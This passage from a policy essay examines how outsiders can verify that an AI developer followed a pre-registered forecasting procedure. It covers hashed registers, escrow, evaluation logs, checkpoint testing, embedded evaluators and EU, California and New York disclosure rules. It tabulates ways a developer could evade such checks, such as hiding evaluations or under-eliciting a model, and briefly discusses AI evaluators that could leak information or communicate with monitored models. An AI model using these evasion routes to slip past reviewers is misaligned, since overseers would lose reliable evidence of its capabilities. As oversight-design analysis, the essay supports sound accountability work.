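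The developer should also keep making the declared forecast during an override and record it unchanged. If it overrides ten forecasts of about 30% and three crossings follow, the managers were wrong to override the procedure's accurate forecasts. But ten overrides would be far too many for one company, and a developer that gets anywhere near that number should replace its procedure before the next run.

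## Verifying that the declared procedure was followed

A declared procedure constrains a developer only if other people can tell whether the developer followed it. The hypothetical developer could break its commitment undetected in several ways. It could register three procedures and later reveal only the one that gives 9%, or write the procedure after seeing the data and backdate it. It could omit evaluations with high scores, or put so little work into prompts and tools that the scores stay low. It could also split the run into parts, rename a model, or skip a forecast that was due.

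| Evasion | Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Registering several procedures and revealing one | A single public register with one entry per run | An entry too vague to rule out alternatives |
| Backdating | A hash with an outside timestamp | A procedure chosen after private calculations |
| Omitting evaluations | A log entry when each evaluation starts | Tests run outside the logging software |
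| Under-eliciting the model | An outsider's own tests of randomly chosen checkpoints | Small shortfalls that look like noise |
| Splitting or renaming a run | Records that trace each model's weights to their origin | Training on undeclared chips |
| Skipping a forecast | A public calendar, with a missing entry triggering the commitment | A punctual forecast based on bad data |

Splitting a run can prevent the commitment from ever being triggered if its deadline is the end of the run. In the earlier example of a 0.3% daily chance of crossing, a 180-day run has a 42% chance of a crossing, which is above a 25% cutoff. If the developer instead declares four 45-day runs, each has only a 13% chance, so the commitment is never triggered. Any training that starts from an existing checkpoint should therefore count as part of the run that produced the checkpoint.

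A reviewer can't detect a split from model names alone. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when METR studied Anthropic's unreleased models in autumn 2026, it received codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3, which it understood to differ from the internal names. To review a forecast trigger, someone would need a list that links every name to a particular set of weights.

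### Hashes, timestamps and a single register

A cryptographic hash lets a developer prove when a file existed without publishing it. The method has four steps:

1. The developer puts the whole procedure in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 64 characters.
3. It sends the fingerprint, but not the file, to an outside timestamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the date.
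4. Later, the developer gives the file to a reviewer, who calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the signed one.

If the two fingerprints match, the file existed in exactly this form by the signed date. Changing a single character produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The random number keeps the contents secret. Without it, outsiders who knew everything in the file except the cutoff could hash a version for every whole percentage from 1 to 99 and see which one matched.

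The timestamp must come from someone other than the developer, because a developer can put any date on its own website. Even a genuine timestamp applies only to the file that the developer shows. Suppose the developer timestamps three files on the same day, with trend lines that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. When it needs a low forecast, it reveals the first file and deletes the others. The timestamp on that file is valid, but it does not show that the other two existed.

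Even a better hash can't stop a developer from registering several procedures and later revealing only the one that suits its results. To prevent this, the developer and its reviewers have to agree beforehand that only one register counts and that each run gets one entry there. The contents can stay secret, but anyone can count the entries. To change its procedure, the developer adds a numbered amendment and leaves the original in place.

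The keeper of the register could still delete an entry as a favor. To make deletions detectable, each new entry can include the fingerprint of the one before it, so that removing an entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the keeper rewrites the chain to hide the removal, outsiders who keep their own copies can detect the change.

The same register can hold the forecasts. The developer files the fingerprint of its forecast by the end of days 0, 45, 90 and 135, and everyone can see if it misses a deadline.

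### Escrow and outside reruns

Nobody can turn a fingerprint back into the file, so the timestamp is useless if the developer loses the file or claims to have lost it. Escrow solves this problem by having the developer deposit a copy with an independent holder before the first forecast. The holder must release it to named reviewers under stated conditions, such as after each scheduled forecast or in a dispute. The deposit should include the code, software versions, archived data, random seeds and written description. If the contents are sensitive, one holder can keep an encrypted copy and another the key, so neither can read the file alone.

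A reviewer can then repeat the forecast. She checks the deposited file against the register, runs the code on a computer the developer doesn't control, enters the data for that date, and compares the result with the probability the developer reported. For a trend line, this takes minutes, and the two numbers should agree exactly.

Other methods are harder to repeat. An AI forecaster may answer the same question differently each time. If its answers have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the procedure averages 20 of them, two runs that both follow the procedure will typically differ by about 2 points. The developer should declare a tolerance for this difference, perhaps 4 points, and say which forecast counts if the two fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. Nobody can rerun a human panel, because its members remember their first answers and may have learned the result. Panel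 members can instead send sealed answers to the escrow holder before the developer calculates the combined forecast.

### Authentic inputs

All these checks can succeed even if the forecast is badly misleading. Suppose the model's true time horizon is 4 hours, and noise in each evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The developer evaluates the model five times and enters only the lowest score. On average, the lowest of five scores is about 3.1 hours, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. With the 2023 trend line, this lowers the forecast for day 180 from 34% to 13%, below the 25% cutoff. The checks still succeed because the timestamp is genuine, the code is unchanged, and an outside rerun also gives 13%.

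To catch this, a reviewer needs to know about the other four evaluations. The evaluation software could send an entry to the outside register when each test starts. An abandoned test would then leave an entry with no result, which the developer would have to explain. The log should cover every attempt at every task. METR's method of six attempts at each of 228 tasks would produce 1,368 records for one evaluation.

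The reviewer can read a sample of the records, but she has to choose it herself, after the developer can no longer change them. If the developer altered 5% of its records, a random sample of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one altered record, and a sample of 45 has a 90% chance. Sampling won't reveal records that are missing from the log. To look for those, the reviewer could compare the log with records of computing use, although a large company could easily hide a secret evaluation among the computing it uses to serve its customers.

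Records of training compute matter most for forecasts based on scaling laws. In the earlier example, a model trained with 10²⁷ operations had a 31% chance of crossing the capability threshold. If the developer reports only half that compute, the forecast falls to 16%. A reviewer can estimate the true compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed used, and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 180 days, perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The reviewer can roughly check this estimate against electricity and cloud bills.

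The reviewer has to test the model herself to detect weak elicitation. The developer could register a fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights when it saves them, and the reviewer could later choose which checkpoints to test. Some of this access already exists. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. METR received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw reasoning for its June evaluation.

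Testing a finished model through its ordinary interface isn't enough. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement about GPT-4, which said that evaluators would need the final version and would have to fine-tune it themselves (train it further for a particular purpose) to judge its risky capabilities reliably. Even then, they would catch only large shortfalls. The gap between 3.1 and 4 hours is 0.35 doublings, which is smaller than the typical difference of 0.42 between two honest tests with the noise assumed here.

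### Verifying the training run itself

Researchers have also looked for ways to prove how a developer trained a model. In the simplest method, the developer keeps its checkpoints and an exact record of the data used between them. A verifier picks a segment between two checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first, and sees whether the result matches the second.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested several checks on small language models, including GPT-2. A model temporarily does slightly better on data it was just trained on, and one of the checks uses this to help a verifier determine whether the developer used the data it claims. These checks require the developer to reveal its data and weights to the verifier.

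*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove mathematically that training followed a given procedure without revealing the data or the weights. For an image model with 10 million parameters, producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step. Llama 3.1-405B has roughly 40,000 times as many parameters, and large training runs take many steps, so the method is far from practical for leading models.

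A proof about a declared run doesn't rule out an undeclared one, just as a timestamp on one file doesn't rule out a second file. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are processing. Inspectors could then sample chips and check that each snapshot belongs to a declared run. The paper did not demonstrate this design, which would require an inventory of chips and their owners' cooperation.

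The hypothetical developer could start with only logs and outside tests of checkpoints. Because its forecast depends mainly on evaluation scores, these would address most of the risk that it didn't follow the procedure. Proofs of training would matter more if the procedure relied on a scaling law or if reviewers suspected a hidden run.

### Contracted auditors and government institutes

An auditor hired by the developer can get wide access by contract but has a conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the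 companies they assess.

Nonprofits have a milder version of this problem. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it discloses in *Featured Research* that companies give it access and computing credits. Even a developer that doesn't pay its evaluator can choose a different one next time. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having someone other than the developer assign them would remove more of the pressure to please developers than a promise of independence can.

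Government institutes don't have to win business from the developer. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers tell national AI safety institutes about early signs of dangerous capabilities as soon as they identify them, and that the institutes share this information with institutes in other countries that can protect it. An institute could also keep the register of forecasts. The US and UK institutes received early access to o3, according to OpenAI's survey answers, but that access depended on the company's consent. A government may also want its country's developers to move quickly, which would give its institute its own conflict of interest.

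### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Agreeing on terms was harder. As late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

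Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object to redactions in public. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow assignment and needs approval to publish.

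Access like METR's would probably be enough to verify the hypothetical developer's procedure. To find out how many evaluations a team ran, a reviewer needs the logs and the freedom to ask the people who ran the tests whether any are missing, but she doesn't need the architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team, and that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. This separation protects secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's conclusions.

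*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critique by the blogger thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. METR may sample checkpoints and test records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is close to the access needed to check a forecast, but METR's task is to look for misaligned behavior. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. The blogger argues that the evaluators will have much less access than employees do, and that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

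One term would make inputs especially hard to verify, because it bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a team had discarded a high score, and the logs didn't record it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

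Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees, citing its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, a commitment that relies on employees to report missing evaluations should explicitly protect those who do.

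### What deep access has revealed so far

An outside evaluator has already seen an AI company's internal forecasts. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began before the September pledge and is separate from it. The private records METR used included forecasts of future models' metrics, according to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Nobody had asked METR to check those forecasts against a procedure registered in advance.

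In its public risk report from August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In a private version, it called a speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR did something like an outside recalculation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

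This kind of disagreement would matter under a forecast trigger, because a small difference in a measured figure can put a forecast on the other side of the cutoff. METR could identify it only because it saw the private numbers, so readers can't repeat the work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details could help others go faster.

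Even with access, a reviewer might not catch deliberate deception. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR relied largely on material and answers from Anthropic, and it didn't expect its practices at the time to withstand a developer trying to game the review. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

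### AI evaluators with read-only access

AI evaluators could read every log, which no human team can do, and repeat their checks daily. Abaluck wants AI evaluators to make the forecasts themselves, but the same access would let them verify a developer's own forecast. They could search for evaluations missing from the register, compare compute records with the training plan, and trace renamed models to their earlier checkpoints.

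An evaluator with read-only access can't change the developer's files, but it can still leak information. Abaluck gives the example of a Claude model with access to all of OpenAI's code, which might let Anthropic reconstruct that code. He therefore wants sealed environments with very limited outputs. To verify someone else's forecast, an evaluator would also need to report findings such as "the day-45 inputs omit two evaluations", and a human would have to approve such messages.

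The evaluator's reliability also depends on the files it receives. Abaluck therefore calls for regular audits of whether the developer has supplied everything, but the auditors would also need to establish that their inputs are authentic. He also wants any communication between an evaluator and a monitored model to trigger an immediate alarm and harsh regulatory consequences. AI evaluators would make a human reviewer much faster, but someone would still have to inspect the computers and talk to the staff.

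### Compliance reviews and audit laws

Reviewers can verify a commitment only if it is clear what would count as breaking it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Vague wording often made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

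*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party assess whether a company is following its own framework, and describes versions of this review from minimal to comprehensive. A forecast trigger would suit such a review better than most existing clauses do, because a reviewer can give a yes-or-no answer on whether the developer registered a forecast on day 45 and started work when the forecast exceeded the cutoff.

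NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the voluntary White House accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The pledge doesn't mention forecasts.

Among binding rules, the EU's come closest to allowing this kind of verification, because the AI Office receives the estimates that companies make under Measure 1.1 and can ask whether they are justified. But the code doesn't require companies to register a procedure in advance, so the office can't ask whether they followed one.

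An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 covers a forecast trigger only if the trigger is part of the documents or practices that auditors have to examine. An audit that compares a developer's conduct with its own framework covers the forecasting procedure only if the developer has put that procedure in the framework. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help with the choice of reviewer but doesn't by itself add forecasts to the review.

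California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If the hypothetical developer wrote its forecast trigger into its framework and then skipped all four forecasts, it might face four fines totaling at most $4 million, compared with the $40 million that the safeguards it avoided would have cost.

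## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

A forecast-triggered commitment should specify who learns what, and when. An auditor needs the complete files to check a forecast, a regulator may have to prepare for a dangerous model or enforce the developer's promise, and the public needs to know whether the developer kept it. But disclosing everything to everyone immediately would also help rivals and thieves.

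### The case for early disclosure

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. They made an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but said they should still share it with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what companies could disclose under these promises before a training run starts.

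His list includes the expected dates of the run, the computing power, a description of the data, and the expected capability of the finished model, including whether it will approach a risk threshold. Early notice gives governments time to prepare their cybersecurity and police responses, and lets evaluators plan their work. Outsiders can also check the developer's claims against each other. If the computing power, training time and amount of data all suggest a much stronger model than the developer predicts, a regulator can ask the developer to explain the difference. After the run, anyone who has the prediction can compare it with the result.

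Belfield expects the burden to be small because companies already have this information. A developer with a forecast trigger certainly would, since it has to make the forecast anyway.

He divides recipients into the public and trusted actors. For example, a company could publicly confirm that its security protections meet its commitments and give the details only to governments. He doesn't say which group should be told about expected capability. He notes that companies may consider this information commercially sensitive, and that the drawbacks of publishing it have to be weighed against the benefits.

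### What secrecy protects

A single published probability can reveal a developer's computing plans or the capability of an unreleased model. In the earlier scaling-law example, a rival that knew the formula and the 31% forecast could work out that the developer planned to use about 10²⁷ operations. Similarly, if the hypothetical developer published its 34% forecast and the 2023 trend line behind it, anyone could calculate that its best model has a time horizon of about 4 hours.

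Belfield notes that rivals could also learn about costs and release dates, and might change their plans to get ahead. A developer that announces an 81% chance of tripling its time horizon in six months gives rivals a reason to hurry. But leading companies can already fit the same trend line to METR's public results, so they may learn less from the announcement than the developer fears.

Forecasts could also move share prices. Investors might welcome a high chance of a much stronger model or worry about the cost of the safeguards. Employees or auditors who saw the forecast early could trade on it. The developer could limit such trading by giving few people early access and publishing the forecast to everyone at a fixed time.

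Theft is a more serious problem. If the developer announced on day 0 that its commitment had been triggered, attackers would learn that it expects a very valuable model and won't finish protecting it until day 90. Belfield is less worried about revealing which data center a company will use, since he thinks this will become increasingly obvious anyway. Skilled attackers probably already assume that every leading company's next model is worth stealing, but without a public announcement they may not know which company is still building its defenses.

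### What partial disclosure loses

A developer can give the public less than the exact forecast. The table uses the 31% forecast with a 25% cutoff, on the assumption that a rival knows the formula.

| What the public sees at the time | What a rival can infer about compute | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| "31%" | About 10²⁷ operations | Nothing is lost |
| "Between 25% and 50%" | Between 8 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ | Exact accuracy |
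| "Above the cutoff" | More than 8 × 10²⁶ | How far the forecast was from the cutoff |
| Nothing until a later date | Nothing until then | Whether the developer is acting in time |
| A sealed record | Nothing | Anything, until someone opens it |

A probability band hides little, because its ends differ by only a factor of 2.5 in compute. The cutoff must also be a boundary between bands. If the developer reported "between 20% and 40%", outsiders could not tell whether a 25% cutoff had required the developer to act.

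Reporting only whether the forecast exceeded the cutoff keeps more information private, but makes it hard to judge the procedure. Suppose a commitment isn't triggered in any of 20 training runs, and three of those runs cross the threshold being forecast. The public record would be the same whether the forecasts were all 24% or all 1%, even though the procedure did reasonably well in the first case, where about five crossings were expected, and failed badly in the second.

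With delayed release, the public eventually gets everything, but too late for its pressure to change what the developer does. The release date must also be firm. If a developer promises to publish its forecasts "when the model is released" and then uses the model only internally, it never has to publish them. A sealed record has a similar weakness, because the fingerprint can later prove what the forecast was only if someone has a duty to open the file.

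Delaying publication by the lead time avoids much of the danger. The hypothetical developer could publish the result of its day-0 forecast on day 90, when the safeguards are due if the commitment was triggered. Attackers would then learn about the gap only when it was due to close, and the public could immediately ask whether the developer had finished. Until then, only the regulator and the auditor could put pressure on the developer. The delay shouldn't grow if the safeguards are late, because the developer could then hide its failure for as long as it lasted.

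Every forecast needs the same delay before publication. If the developer published low forecasts immediately and held back only the high ones, a delay would reveal that the commitment had been triggered.

### A disclosure schedule

The schedule below combines these options for the hypothetical developer. All the entries are invented.

| When | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Event, cutoff, response, forecast dates and fingerprint of the procedure | The same, plus planned compute and training dates | The full procedure |
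| Days 0, 45, 90 and 135 | Notice that the developer has filed a forecast; 90 days later, whether it exceeded the cutoff | The probability, the same day | Evaluation logs, data and code |
| When the commitment fires | Progress on the safeguards, in the 90-day notice | Same-day notice with the deadline | Evidence that work has started |
| On an amendment | A numbered register entry, the same day | The change and reasons, before it takes effect | Old and new versions |
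| On an override | Reasons and approvals, in the 90-day notice | The request, before it takes effect | The forecast and the written reasons |
| After the run | All forecasts and the outcome, on release or within 12 months, whichever is sooner | The same, immediately | Everything needed to repeat the forecasts |

Before training, the public needs to know the forecast event, the probability cutoff and the promised response so that it can tell whether the developer later changes its promise. It doesn't need the formula, and publishing it would help rivals work out the developer's compute. The regulator needs the planned compute and dates to make the comparisons Belfield describes, and the auditor needs the full procedure to repeat the forecast.

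The regulator should get every forecast probability, even those below the cutoff. A rise from 2% to 20% doesn't trigger a commitment with a 25% cutoff, but a government might want to start preparing hospitals or power companies at 10%. When a forecast does trigger the commitment, the regulator needs to know that day because the 90 days for building the safeguards have begun.

The public can learn about amendments immediately, as long as the notice doesn't reveal the forecast. But a developer needs an override only if its commitment has been triggered, so announcing one to the public early would reveal the result. The regulator and auditor still need to know about an override at once, since they may be the only people outside the company who can object in time.

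After the run, the public needs the whole series of forecasts, including those that triggered no action. Independent researchers can then score them, and people outside the developer can see whether revisions were erratic or always moved in a convenient direction. If a figure must stay secret, the developer can describe what it removed and why, and keep the original.

### Why the developer must report when nothing happens

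If a developer has to report only when a forecast triggers its commitment, outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether the forecast was below the cutoff or the developer never made one.

Even a longer silence is only weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose an honest developer's forecasts exceed the cutoff 10% of the time, while a dishonest developer skips any forecast it expects to be high and so never reports anything. If the forecasts are independent, the honest developer will also be silent on all four dates about 66% of the time. After four silent dates, someone who initially thought the two equally likely would raise her estimate of the chance of dishonesty from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.66), or about 60%.

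Developers with low forecasts might publish them to reassure people, so silence would suggest a high forecast, but only if everyone knew that a forecast was due. The developer should therefore publish the dates its forecasts are due and file a notice on each date, in the same format whatever the result. Anyone can then see that day if a notice is missing, and a missing notice triggers the commitment.

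If the run ends early, the developer should announce this so that later gaps don't look like evasion. Between runs, it could publish a short quarterly statement that no run is in progress. Without it, outsiders couldn't tell whether no forecast was due or the developer had failed to register a run.

A duty to report also makes dishonesty easier to punish. California and New York both prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These bans do little about a developer that makes no statement, but one that must file a report on day 45 has to tell the truth, visibly fail to file, or risk a penalty for lying.

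### What the EU requires

The EU's rules require a forecast of future capability tiers, but California's and New York's do not. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must give the AI Office their unredacted framework, including the timeline estimates under Measure 1.1, within five business days of approving it.

Companies must also keep the framework up to date and record how and why it changed. The AI Office can therefore follow revisions to the estimates, but the code doesn't set a forecast schedule for each training run. A company must review its framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is becoming inadequate. Without such a reason, the hypothetical developer's 180-day run could begin and end between two reviews.

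The code doesn't require companies to score their old estimates. They must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set safety margins, which may let the AI Office ask about past forecasts. But the code treats information about future developments as "subject to change", so it would be hard to hold a company to an estimate that proved wrong.

Measure 4.2 comes closer to a forecast trigger. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will "soon" become unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. The code doesn't specify a probability or define "soon".

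Companies must also send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they put a model on the market. It includes a general description of how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capability. The report arrives too late to help with the training run that produced the model, but it could help the office assess forecasts for the next one. For their most capable models, companies must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

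The public gets much less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, criticized the code for limiting public scrutiny in this way. OpenAI's public summary gives no timelines, and it also serves as the company's framework under California's law.

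The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory and have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement and August 2, 2027 as the deadline for older models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish frameworks that cover capability thresholds and safeguards, and must summarize their risk assessments when they deploy a model.

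They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. None of these duties requires developers to forecast a crossing. A developer that made no assessment would arguably have nothing to send, so a missing summary, like a missing forecast, is ambiguous.

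If a developer includes a forecast trigger in its framework, it must publish any material change and the reasons within 30 days. This is too slow to prevent abuse, because the developer could raise its cutoff on day 44, avoid triggering the commitment on day 45, and not tell the public until day 74.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar but takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires developers to send confidential summaries every three months, but they need the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened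 a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and that a new research center at Binghamton University will help review frameworks.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a forecast | Yes, of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | No | No |
| Forecasting method | Company's choice, with reasons | No requirement | No requirement |
| Revised forecasts | Updated framework and record of changes | No requirement | No requirement |
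| Later accuracy | No duty to score forecasts | No requirement | No requirement |
| Who sees the information | AI Office sees the forecast; the public may not | Framework is public; the state gets internal-use summaries | The same, and the state may share summaries with other agencies |

New York could require forecasts more easily. The office that administers the act can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency, which seems broad enough to cover a duty to file scheduled forecasts. Other states might then see the forecasts too. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

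New York's penalties are also higher. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the hypothetical developer skipped all four forecasts and each counted as a separate violation, it could owe $10 million in New York, compared with $4 million in California. Even the New York total is far less than the safeguards cost.

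A proposed New York bill, RAISE Act 2.0, could change that. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, it would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation, so a 40-day violation could cost as much as the safeguards. The bill would also require quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings.
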